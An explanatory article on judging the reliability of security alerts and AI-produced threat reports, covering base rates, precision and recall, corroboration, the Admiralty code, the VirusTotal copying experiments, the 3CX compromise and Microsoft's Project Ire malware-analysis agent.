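# Deciding whether to trust security alerts and threat reports produced by AI systems

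## What makes an alert or a threat report reliable

Organisations that run computer networks rely on alerts, which are automatic messages that some activity on a computer or network may be an attack. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and their tools. Security companies and government agencies issue it as written reports or machine-readable lists. Most of the lists consist of indicators of compromise, which are checkable traces of an attack, such as a domain name, a network address or a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents). Software has raised alerts since the 1980s, but people wrote almost all reports on attackers and claims that a program has a flaw until language models (AI systems trained on text to read and write language) started to draft and rank them.

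A security team has to decide how to respond to a warning before it knows whether the warning is right. Acting on a wrong one may cut a working server off from the network for nothing, while ignoring a correct one leaves an attacker inside. The team can consider how the source's earlier warnings turned out when somebody checked them, and whether the new warning is confirmed by another source that would not make the same mistakes. Intelligence services have long judged human informants this way. In their foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* by Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), the chair of the UK's Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of the signals agency GCHQ wrote that questions of source validation "apply just as much to AI systems" as to traditional sources.

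### One alert, from sensor to decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in an accounts department opens an emailed invoice in a word processor. The word processor starts PowerShell, a program administrators use to run commands, and PowerShell contacts a domain registered two days earlier. A sensor on the clerk's laptop, a small program that logs what other programs do, records each step as an event.

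Even a small network produces more events than anyone can read. Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), estimated that a site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users could generate about 1,000,000 log records a day. The sensor therefore passes its events to a detector, a program that picks out the suspicious ones. Axelsson describes two designs. Signature detection uses descriptions of bad behaviour written in advance, in this case a rule against word processors that start PowerShell. It handles known attacks quickly but does badly on attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. It can detect new attacks, but a patient attacker can gradually train it to treat his activity as normal.

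When a detection rule matches, the detector sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. The alert waits in a queue for triage, the first decision on whether to close it or pass it on for investigation. A junior analyst, a fixed script or a language model may do the triage. Researchers have started to measure how accurately language models do it.

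Suppose an analyst checks the alert. She finds the domain on two lists of malicious domains, but both entries have the same date and the same misspelt comment, so one publisher may have copied the other. She looks up the file's fingerprint and finds nothing. Then she phones the supplier, using a number from an old contract rather than the one on the invoice. The supplier confirms that it sent the file, that its new invoice template fetches exchange rates when it opens, and that it registered the domain on Monday for this purpose. She closes the alert as a false positive, a warning about something harmless.

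The telephone call settled the matter because the supplier's answer did not depend on the detector or on either list. That answer was close to ground truth, the verified answer used to score a warning. The call took perhaps twenty minutes, too long to repeat for every alert in the queue. But if she had closed the alert on a hunch and been wrong, it would have been a false negative, a missed attack, and quite possibly nobody would have known for months.

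### Precision, recall, base rate and calibration

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 events, 50 of which are real attacks. It raises 200 alerts, and 40 of them concern real attacks.

Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it detects, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The base rate, the share of examined events that are real attacks, is 50 in 1,000,000. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that set off an alert, is 160 out of 999,950, or 0.016%.

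People often confuse the last of these with precision. A seller can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 0.016% for a detector even when four in five of its alerts are false. The advertised rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of harmless events. The figure that matters at triage is the share of alerts that are false, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of alerts. Axelsson calls recall the detection rate, the false-positive rate the false alarm rate, and precision the "Bayesian detection rate".

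Some systems also attach a confidence to each warning. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it marks 200 alerts as "90% likely to be an attack" and about 180 of them are attacks, it is well calibrated at that level. A system can be well calibrated but not very useful, for example if it gives every event the same tiny probability, equal to the base rate of attacks. A detector may also rank events very well, with the real attacks near the top, even though its stated probabilities are far too high.

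### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

Axelsson's argument starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the 1% who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher chance because they ignore how rare the disease is (its base rate), and this mistake is the base-rate fallacy in his paper's title.

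Intrusion detection has the same shape. Take a network with 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 a day.
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000 a day.
- Precision: 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%.

So an analyst who picks an alert from the queue at random has a 1% chance of finding an attack behind it. This precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. Even if recall rose to 100%, precision would still be about 1%.

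| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

The same result comes out faster with odds, and the odds form makes it easy to add more evidence later. It takes three steps.

1. Write the base rate as odds. Ten malicious events against 999,990 harmless ones is about 1 to 100,000.
2. Work out the likelihood ratio of an alert: how often the detector fires on an attack, divided by how often it fires on a harmless event. Here that is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990.
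3. Multiply. The odds become 990 to 100,000, or about 1 to 101, which is a probability of about 1%.

A likelihood ratio of 990 is very strong evidence, but the odds of an attack started at one in a hundred thousand, so it raises them only to about one in a hundred.

This also explains one way stated confidence goes wrong. Suppose the developers trained the detector on a collection in which half the events were attacks, as is convenient when real attacks are scarce. In that collection the starting odds are 1 to 1, an alert moves them to 990 to 1, and a confidence of 99.9% is calibrated. If the same detector is then used on the network above without adjusting for the lower base rate, it will still report 99.9% confidence, but only one in a hundred of its alerts will be right.

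Axelsson himself assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten of the million log records, and asked how low the false-positive rate would have to be. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alerts would be real. With a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% would be. Precision fell to about 2% when he grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and allowed 100 false alerts a day, which might seem few enough for a person to check. He expected people to ignore the alarm by that point.

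That remark about people is the least certain part of Axelsson's case. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in power stations, steel mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. If this carries over to a SOC, low precision also reduces recall, because analysts close alerts about real attacks that the detector caught. Axelsson also recalls old advice among burglars to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

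He compared his requirement with the test results published by then. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which on his assumptions meant that between one alert in ten and one in a thousand was real. The best signature detectors came close to meeting his requirement. All the anomaly detectors he could find numbers for had rates at least ten times too high.

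The arithmetic is not in dispute, but Axelsson admitted that his inputs were guesses, and his model treats each event as a separate yes-or-no question. Real intrusions often last for days and leave traces in many places, so a detector that links events together gets several chances to catch the same attacker. Axelsson also conceded that someone posing as a legitimate user would probably touch far more than ten records. But he expected the problem to get worse as the base rate fell, since faster computers write more logs and attacks were unlikely to multiply as quickly. More than twenty years later, Erbacher and colleagues (2022) revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found false positives still relatively numerous, and asked researchers to study them as closely as successful detections. A post from the technology publisher O'Reilly, which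 also builds on Axelsson, recommends recording better logs and tuning detections narrowly, both to reduce the false-positive rate.

By contrast, an event that the detector does not flag is almost certainly harmless. The detector in the example misses 0.1 attacks a day among nearly 999,000 unflagged events, so an unflagged event is malicious about one time in ten million. This low rate is little evidence of the detector's skill, because almost every event was harmless to begin with.

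### What a second detector adds

When an alert has only a 1% chance of being real, the obvious remedy is corroboration, or support from a second source. A security team could add a second detector with the same 99% recall and 0.1% false-positive rate as the first, and escalate only events that both detectors flag.

If the two detectors make errors independently, a harmless event that fooled the first is no more likely than any other harmless event to fool the second. The second alert then has the full likelihood ratio of 990. Multiplying the odds after the first alert, 1 to 101, by 990 gives 9.8 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. Each day, the second detector confirms 9.8 of the 9.9 true alerts and only one of the 1,000 false ones. The drawback is small, since the pair misses one attack every five days, compared with one every ten for the first detector alone.

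Now suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false positives, perhaps because both use the same list of bad domains. Among events the first detector has flagged, the second flags 99% of the attacks and 50% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.5, or about 2. The odds of an attack rise from 1:101 to about 1:51, a probability of about 2%. Each day the two detectors agree on 9.8 attacks and 500 false positives.

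| Share of the first detector's false positives that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second alert | False positives both raise, per day | Probability of an attack when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 990 | 1 | 91% |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 49% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 50% | about 2 | 500 | 2% |
| 100% | about 1 | 1,000 | 1% |

If the second detector repeats even one in a hundred of the first one's mistakes, an alert they agree on is no more likely to be real than false. Even without copying, 91% is probably unattainable in practice, because some harmless activity, such as an administrator running an unusual script at three in the morning, looks suspicious to any detector.

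The second detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% in every row of the table, so testing the detectors one at a time would not reveal any of this. To find out whether two detectors are independent, someone has to run both on the same harmless events and count how often both raise a false alarm.

British officials seem to understand this. Hughes and colleagues interviewed people across UK intelligence and assessment bodies and ran an exercise with senior officials in 2023 and early 2024. They found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-assisted intelligence when they also had support from non-AI sources whose workings they could follow. This is a sound rule of thumb, because a human informant is unlikely to share a classifier's blind spots. But it can fail when the human source isn't independent. If an analyst writes a report from the same faulty log that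 the detector used, the report adds no new evidence.

### How much a clean record proves

The calculations above all assume that the error rates are known. In practice, a team has to estimate them from cases that somebody has checked, and it will be most tempted to rely on a record with no errors.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives doctors a rule for this situation. If they have performed an operation n times without a particular complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the complication's rate is 3/n, as long as n is above 30. The paper credits the rule to Hanley.

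If a source errs with probability p, the chance that n checked cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. If the true error rate were higher than that, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be less than 5%.

Thirty correct reports in a row are therefore consistent with an error rate as high as about 10%. The limit falls to about 1% after 300 correct reports and about 0.1% after 3,000. One mistake among the n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

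For alerts, the rule makes a low false-positive rate much easier to show than a low miss rate. To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a team needs 3,000 harmless events that set off no alert. Any network produces that many within minutes, though somebody must verify that they were harmless. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks, the team needs 300 real attacks, all caught. On the example network, with ten attacks a day, that takes a month, and only if the team has some other way of finding every attack. A firm that suffers three serious intrusions a year would need a century. Claims about recall therefore usually have to rest on staged attacks, and their reliability depends on whether real attackers behave like the staged ones.

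The rule holds only if future cases resemble the checked ones, and in security they often don't. Axelsson discusses the most ambitious test of his day, which Lincoln Labs ran for the US defence research agency DARPA on simulated traffic, modelled partly on a large Air Force base. When the testers introduced attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen, detection rates fell sharply. False positives did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspected that this was only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. He could not check this because US export restrictions kept him from getting the data. An attacker who can buy the same detector will vary his methods until they no longer raise alerts, and the detector's record will then describe attacks that are no longer used.

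The n cases also have to be separate. If a faulty rule correctly flags 300 copies of the same virus, the team has tested the rule on only one virus.

People use upper 95% limits such as 3/n to be conservative, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this may backfire when the limits go into later predictions or decisions. Suppose a detector has raised no alerts on 3,000 harmless events, and a cautious manager enters the upper limit of 0.1% as its false-positive rate. On the example network, this gives a precision of 1%, so the manager tells the team to give the alerts low priority. The true rate may well be 0.001%, in which case half of the alerts are real attacks, and the team is giving them low priority too. The paper advises being "candid" instead, which means using everything known about the source, including how similar sources have performed, and carrying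 the whole range of plausible error rates through the calculation.

### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have a much older and cruder notation for the same two things, the source's record and independent confirmation. The Admiralty code, or NATO system, gives each piece of information a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is graded B2. SANS, a security training organisation, presents the code to people who work with cyber threat intelligence. *Admiralty Scale*, a set of machine-readable tags, lets software store the grades with each item.

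The left and middle columns below condense the definitions in STANAG 2511, NATO's standard of January 2003, as posted by Valentina Dragos. The right column adapts them for machine sources and is not part of the standard.

| Grade | NATO's meaning for a source | What it could mean for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | This version has a long checked record on this kind of network, with hardly an error |
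| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in the particular case | A good checked record, but the present case differs from the checked ones |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally | A few dozen checked cases; even if all were right, errors could run to 10% |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than right | Precision below 50% |
| E | Unreliable: deserves no confidence | Fires as readily on harmless events as on attacks |
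| F | Cannot be judged: not used before | A new product, or a new version of an old one |

| Grade | NATO's meaning for the information | Example for a machine's alert or report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed: it certainly comes from a different source than what is already known | The firewall's own log shows the connection that the laptop's sensor reported |
| 2 | Probably true: independence is not guaranteed, but earlier reports make it likely enough | Several detectors agree, and may share a list or training data |
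| 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, no conflict with known behaviour | A single alert that fits a familiar method of attack |
| 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour | A report blames a group for an attack unlike its earlier ones |
| 5 | Improbable: flatly contradicts earlier information | An alert about activity on a laptop that was in a repair shop with its disk removed |
| 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with | A claimed attack method that nobody has seen before |

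A grade of 1 requires certainty that the information has a separate origin. Without that certainty the grade is 2, however many reports agree. The analyst with two matching domain lists could therefore give no better than a 2. After the telephone call, she could give the opposite conclusion a 1. Later NATO wording is looser. A draft of NATO's intelligence procedures, AJP-2.1, labels the top grade "Completely credible", which no longer mentions other sources.

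The letters are harder to apply to machines. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) treats the reliability scale as a measure of the source's honesty, which a detector doesn't have. A US version of the scale, which appears in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), is easier to apply. It covers authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, and bases the letter on the source's previous reporting. For a machine, authenticity means whether the alert really came from the detector and not from an intruder who has taken control of it, and competency means the detector's measured error rates. NATO's draft similarly bases the rating for information from a sensor partly on knowledge of how accurate that particular sensor system is.

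A NATO reliability letter based on past warnings reflects the base rate of attacks as well as the quality of the detector, so a letter earned on one network doesn't carry over to another. The detector in the worked example, with a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, is wrong in 99 alerts out of 100. By NATO's wording it deserves a D, or sometimes an E. On a network where half of all events were attacks, the same program would be right in 999 alerts out of 1,000 and earn an A. An organisation that passes on a machine's alerts would help the recipient more by stating the recall and the false-positive rate, which the recipient can combine with the base rate on its own network to work out the precision there.

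In the US version, an F does not necessarily mean that the source is untrustworthy, only that there is no history to judge it by. Human informants take time to build a record and leave this grade, but they don't return to it afterwards. Strictly speaking, a detector or a language model returns to F every time its developer ships a new version, because the cases that were checked came from the old version. Few SOCs can start from scratch with every update, so it is probably sensible to give the old record some weight, but less the more the update changed. *Risk, Trust, and Bias* (2020), which applies the code to software that helps officials assess travellers, uses F6 when neither the source nor the information can be judged. A new model that reports a new kind of attack starts at F6.

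NATO tells its evaluators to grade the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information separately, so that a good grade on one does not raise the other. An F1 is a report from an untested system that something independent has confirmed, so a team can act on it without trusting the system. An A5 is a warning from an excellent source that contradicts what is already known, and it warrants a phone call. The code has no rule for turning a pair of grades into a probability, so people have to estimate it themselves. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) tested how analysts and non-experts do this.

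Turning a grade into a tag on a machine-readable list also removes the reasons for it. A recipient who sees "confirmed by other sources" next to a domain name cannot tell from the tag whether someone phoned a supplier or found the domain on two lists with the same misspelling.

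## When antivirus engines agree: a copying experiment and the 3CX alerts

Analysts face the problem of the two matching lists whenever they look up a suspicious file. Many use VirusTotal, a Google-owned website. According to an article from The Register that MalwareTips reposted, anyone can upload a file there. The site runs the file through a collection of antivirus engines, the programs that check whether a file is malicious, and lists which engines flagged it. The result looks like a score, such as 3 detections out of 70.

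If forty companies had each taken the file apart and found a virus in it, the high score would be corroboration and the analyst could stop there. Antivirus companies also scan suspicious files with each other's engines, but they use the results to guide their own analysis. *On the way to better testing*, a Securelist article from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, gives the example of ten rival products that all call a file a Trojan downloader, a program that fetches other malicious software, so the analyst knows where to start looking.

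However, VirusTotal does not run the complete products. Stevens (2008), who questioned VirusTotal's Julio Canto, explained that the site then used 32 command-line scanners that needed no installation. Such a scanner inspects a file. The full product on a laptop may also monitor what a program does as it runs, so the two can disagree about the same file.

VirusTotal also forwards files to the companies whose engines missed them. In the site's early years, some companies asked to receive only files that a minimum number of rival engines had already flagged. One engine's detection can therefore lead to another's, and readers can't tell from the score whether the second company analysed the file or trusted the first.

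Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to trust each other's labels. Magazines ranked products by how many files each one detected in a huge collection, and testers could check only some of those files by hand. For the rest, according to Securelist, they relied on the reputation of the file's supplier and on how many engines flagged it. A product could therefore lose marks for ignoring a harmless file that its rivals had flagged.

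### Ten harmless files with a false label

Kaspersky Lab demonstrated the effect to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 harmless programs and added a false detection for ten of them to its own engine. Over the next few days it uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal again. After ten days, other companies' engines flagged all ten falsely labelled files, and up to 14 companies flagged a single file.

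Later accounts describe the experiment slightly inaccurately. *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, an August 2015 Reuters report carried by iTnews, mentions only the ten labelled files. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) credits the experiment to a German computer magazine, which had run a different, earlier test with a single clean file. Kaspersky Lab added a false detection for that file at the magazine's request, and some months later more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

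The ten unlabelled files were the control group. They could have shown how many engines flag such programs when there is no label to copy, but Securelist reports no result for them. It acknowledges that some of the detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, which are rules of thumb that flag a file because it resembles malicious ones.

ESET, a rival company whose engine had flagged none of the files, argued this point in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010). Several companies had flagged only one or two of the ten files, so the figure of 14 was a maximum and the typical company copied much less. One company had labelled the files "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. The journalist Larry Seltzer had also reported that at least two products flagged a trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings, so those engines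 may have been reacting to how Kaspersky Lab built its files. ESET suspected that the false labels had led to a rule against that compiler's output, which would mean the error had spread beyond the original ten files.

Boris Sharov, the chief executive of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once. A week later, half the products flagged them, although Dr.Web's own engine never had. The first seven detections were ordinary false positives, and Sharov took the later ones as evidence that companies were following each other.

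Kaspersky Lab admitted on Securelist that people could find files its own engine had flagged because of other scanners. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* (2010) reports that, in the same year, Kaspersky Lab had to remove a detection for a harmless test file belonging to Panda, a competitor.

One of these tests used ten files, another used one, and Dr.Web's used two. They show that a false label can spread, but they don't measure how often that happens or what share of an ordinary score comes from copying.

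There is also a decent argument for copying. ESET's researchers wrote that a virus laboratory received tens of thousands of samples a day and had to automate as much as it could. A commenter under the KrebsOnSecurity article argued that files a reputable rival has already classified are the least likely to be rubbish, and that companies working together would naturally divide the work. This is quite persuasive for a customer who wants protection tonight, but if one company does the analysis and thirteen others accept it, an analyst who reads a score of 14 is seeing only one company's opinion.

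Kaspersky Lab and ESET soon settled their quarrel in a joint statement, *Cascading false positives*, published on Securelist. They agreed that multiple scanners are valuable as a first step before detailed analysis. They added that Hispasec, the Spanish company that then ran VirusTotal, had never endorsed the service as a way to validate samples.

### The allegations of sabotage

Five years later, two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky Lab had gone on to exploit the weakness in secret. According to their account, carried by iTnews, the company spent more than ten years tricking rivals such as Microsoft, AVG and Avast into flagging harmless files, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against companies he thought were copying his software.

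In the technique they described, an engineer takes a common, legitimate program, injects bad code into it and sends the result to VirusTotal anonymously. Rival engines correctly flag the doctored file, but if it is close enough to the original, they flag the original too. Unlike in the 2010 experiment, a company could be fooled without ever looking at a rival's verdict, because all the companies receive the same doctored file and may draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

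Dennis Batchelder, who directed Microsoft's anti-malware research, recalled many customers complaining in March 2013 that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. It took him about six hours to work out that the code resembled a doctored file Microsoft had earlier ruled malicious. His team then found hundreds, then thousands, of harmless files that someone had altered to look malicious. AVG's former chief technology officer described waves of such files, usually four a year for about four years.

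The attackers are still unknown. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said its only experiment was the public one with 20 files. It also said that it had been a victim in 2012 and that the leading antivirus companies had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer-code attack, and the former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail. By the standards of the Admiralty code, the claim that Kaspersky Lab was responsible rests on two sources who may not be independent, while several companies' accounts support the claim that the attacks took place.

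According to the Reuters report, security executives thought the problem was much smaller by 2015, partly because companies had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict and were spending more on weeding out false positives.

### How labels change over time

A daily record of each engine's verdicts can show whether engines followed each other, which a single score cannot. If one engine repeatedly flags files a few days after another does, across thousands of files, the later engine is probably relying on the earlier one or on something they share.

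Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) collected such records in *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*. To find out how researchers turn dozens of conflicting labels into one answer, they first surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Many of those researchers train or test new detectors on that answer, so a mistake in the labels ends up in the detector. The group then tracked the labels of more than 14,000 files every day for a year and released the data in Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*.

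Researchers often set a threshold and treat a file as malicious if at least t engines flag it. Zhu and colleagues found that this makes labels more stable, since the label no longer changes when one engine reverses its verdict, but that a badly chosen threshold causes problems. Relying on a few reputable engines did not always work well either. They also found groups of engines whose labels were too strongly correlated to count as independent, and some engines that did little real analysis of the files and easily produced false positives.

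Correlation doesn't prove copying. Antivirus companies license each other's engines, as the Reuters report noted, so two products may agree because they run the same engine. Whether the cause is copying or a shared engine, five detections from one correlated group provide little more evidence than one.

A collection of 14,000 files is small compared with what VirusTotal receives. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. For an analyst with one file and little time, the practical lessons from the first study are to check which engines make up the score and to look again a few days later.

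### 3CX, March 2023

The opposite failure, a low score for a real attack, happened with 3CX, which makes software for phone calls over the internet. More than 600,000 companies use the software, and the security company SentinelOne put the number of daily users at over 12 million. In early 2023 attackers tampered with the 3CX desktop app, so customers who installed an official update also installed malicious code.

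The preparations went back some way. Tenable's *3CX desktop app for Windows and macOS reportedly compromised* (2023) notes that the attackers' store of second-stage files on the code-hosting site GitHub dated from December 2022, and that one of the tampered files carried a 3CX digital signature from 3 March. The alerts came later:

- **Wednesday 22 March.** SentinelOne's product, which watches how programs behave on a computer, started to raise alerts about the app and block it. Customers who saw these alerts discussed on 3CX's forum whether they were false positives, as MSSP Alert's *Supply chain cyberattacks 3CX VoIP client compromised* reported.
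- **The following week.** SentinelOne's product went on blocking the app. According to TechTarget, the forum's moderators appeared to put the alerts down to an error by SentinelOne and advised customers to take them up with their security vendor. 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, got an all-clear, and got the same result when it checked again a few days later.
- **Wednesday 29 March.** The security company CrowdStrike reported that the app was making contact with attackers' servers and linked the campaign to North Korea. SentinelOne published its own analysis that evening.
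- **Thursday 30 March.** Nick Galea, 3CX's chief executive, confirmed on the forum that the app contained malware and told customers to uninstall it, as RH-ISAC's *Ongoing Campaign Hijacking 3CXDesktopApp to Deliver Infostealer* records. The researcher Patrick Wardle confirmed that the attackers had tampered with the Mac version as well.

Galea explained the delay to The Register, as Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) reports. He said 3CX had not ignored the alerts but had checked the app on VirusTotal. Because VirusTotal "gave our app the all clear", the company took SentinelOne's alert for a false positive, which he said was not unusual for this kind of software. He also said in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that security products flagged the company's apps quite frequently.

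Products other than SentinelOne's may also have flagged the app before CrowdStrike's report. Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023) quotes a post saying that products from CrowdStrike, ESET and Palo Alto Networks did, and that 3CX had told customers the warnings were wrong. If the post is accurate, several products running on customers' computers gave the correct warning while the scanners on VirusTotal gave none.

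SentinelOne's alerts and VirusTotal's results might differ because the alerts came from the app's behaviour, while VirusTotal's scanners mostly inspect files. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2023) noted that the tampered programs carried legitimate signatures, so they would have looked like ordinary 3CX software. Huntress' *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats* found that part of the code waited seven days before contacting its servers, so someone who tested the app for an hour would probably have seen nothing suspicious.

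So VirusTotal was likely to give an all-clear whether or not the app was safe. Suppose, with invented but generous numbers, that it shows no detections for 95% of harmless apps and 90% of newly tampered apps with a valid signature. The likelihood ratio of an all-clear is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06 in favour of the app being harmless. If 3CX initially put the odds that SentinelOne was wrong at 9 to 1, the first check should have raised them to about 9.5 to 1. The second check should have barely changed them, because the same engines were scanning the same app and could miss the same code for the same reasons.

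It was reasonable for 3CX to suspect a false positive at first, as any company would if its clean software set off alerts every month. Its mistake was to settle the question with an uninformative check. It could instead have asked SentinelOne what behaviour had set off the alert, or compared the files it was shipping with the ones it meant to ship. According to 3CX's notice, once the company investigated, it traced the problem within hours to one of the libraries bundled with the app.

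Changing the threshold would not have helped either. Kaspersky Lab's harmless files had as many as 15 detections, including Kaspersky's own, while the compromised app had none. To flag the app, the threshold would have to be zero detections, which would flag every file on VirusTotal.

According to Galea, the "full details" from CrowdStrike changed 3CX's mind. These included the structure of the app's messages to its servers and an encryption key, both of which matched a campaign CrowdStrike had seen on 7 March. 3CX could check such details against its own software, which it could not do with an unexplained alert.

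The company has since improved its process by opening a forum section, 3CX's *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers post alerts and staff pass them on to the security vendor. The old habit still shows in an undated thread, 3CX's *False positive EDR System Alert*. A staff member there marks an ESET alert as a false positive because the customer had sent no updates and nobody else had reported anything similar, although there may be no other reports in the first days of an attack.

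### Project Ire: a verdict with its evidence attached

Microsoft announced an attempt to automate this more detailed kind of answer in August 2025. Project Ire is an agent, which is a language model that can also use tools. It receives a file with no information about where the file came from, works out what the code does and decides whether it is malicious. Experts call this work reverse engineering, and it is slow. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes the procedure:

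1. Automated tools identify the type of file, its structure and the parts that deserve attention.
2. Other tools reconstruct the program's control flow graph, a map of which pieces of code can run after which.
3. The language model goes through the important functions (the program's separate routines) one at a time. It calls on decompilers, which turn machine code back into something readable, and summarises what each function does.
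4. Each result goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that people can inspect afterwards.
5. A validator compares the claims in the draft report with that log, using statements from Microsoft's human experts. The system then writes its final report and gives a verdict.

One published Ire report describes a function that looks for running antivirus programs by name and shuts them down. Ire misidentified another part of the file as a defence against debugging, and the validator marked that claim as unsupported. Microsoft later fixed the cause by updating the decompiler's rules.

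Microsoft tested the system twice. The first test used drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database and the harmless ones from Windows Update. The second test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's other automated tools could classify and that were waiting for human experts. The last two columns below are calculated from Microsoft's figures.

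| Test | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of files that were malicious | Likelihood ratio of a "malicious" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% | about 53% | about 42 |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% | about 55% | 6.5 |

The hard collection held about 2,200 malicious files and 1,800 harmless ones. Ire caught about 580 of the malicious files, missed more than 1,600, and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. A "malicious" verdict raised the probability that a file was malicious from 55% to 89%, but a "benign" verdict lowered it only to 49%. A company in 3CX's position could not have relied on a "benign" verdict to rule out malware.

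If one file in a hundred were malicious, precision would fall to about 30% with the driver test's likelihood ratio and about 6% with the other.

The driver test is easier to doubt than the test on the hard files, because Microsoft says the hard files were newer than the language models' training data but doesn't say this about the drivers. The malicious drivers came from a public database, so the training data may have included information about some of them. *Project Ire*, Microsoft's current page for the project, still repeats the driver figures and leaves out the weaker ones. It also says the system will ship inside Microsoft's Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer.

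On 28 May 2026, Microsoft's researchers picked up a sample on VirusTotal that only 1 of 72 engines flagged. In a single run, without any hints, Ire classified the file as malicious and described how it installed itself and communicated with its servers. These findings matched what the security company Acronis had published about LOTUSLITE, a backdoor, which is a program that gives an attacker remote access. A week after the first check, 7 of 70 engines flagged the file.

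Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* lists the seven detections, two of which, from Kaspersky and the Chinese company Rising, use the family name Dorifel. The score does not show whether both companies analysed the file and reached the same conclusion or one copied the other.

The case is weak evidence of Ire's accuracy. The researchers found the sample by searching for files that behaved as Acronis had described, so they had good reason to expect a malicious one. A single correct verdict also gives no information about false positives.

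### Whether such evidence is better than another vote

The test on hard files gives a partial answer. Microsoft's other tools had already failed to classify those files, so the likelihood ratio of 6.5 measures what Ire adds beyond those tools. In the earlier example of two detectors, the second would add about as much if it repeated 15% of the first one's false positives. Ire is therefore a useful second source, much better than an engine that copies but far from fully independent. A count of the false positives that Ire shares with the VirusTotal engines would settle the question, but Microsoft's figures do not include one.

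Ire's chain of evidence also lets an analyst check its claims, an advantage these figures don't measure. She can only count an engine's label, but when Ire's report names a function that shuts down antivirus programs, she can open that function and look. If the code does what the report describes, she has confirmed the claim from the file itself and hardly needs to consider Ire's record. This takes the skill to read code and perhaps an hour. She may also find that Ire is right where people were wrong. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker of Microsoft described cases in which Ire had correctly contradicted a human expert.

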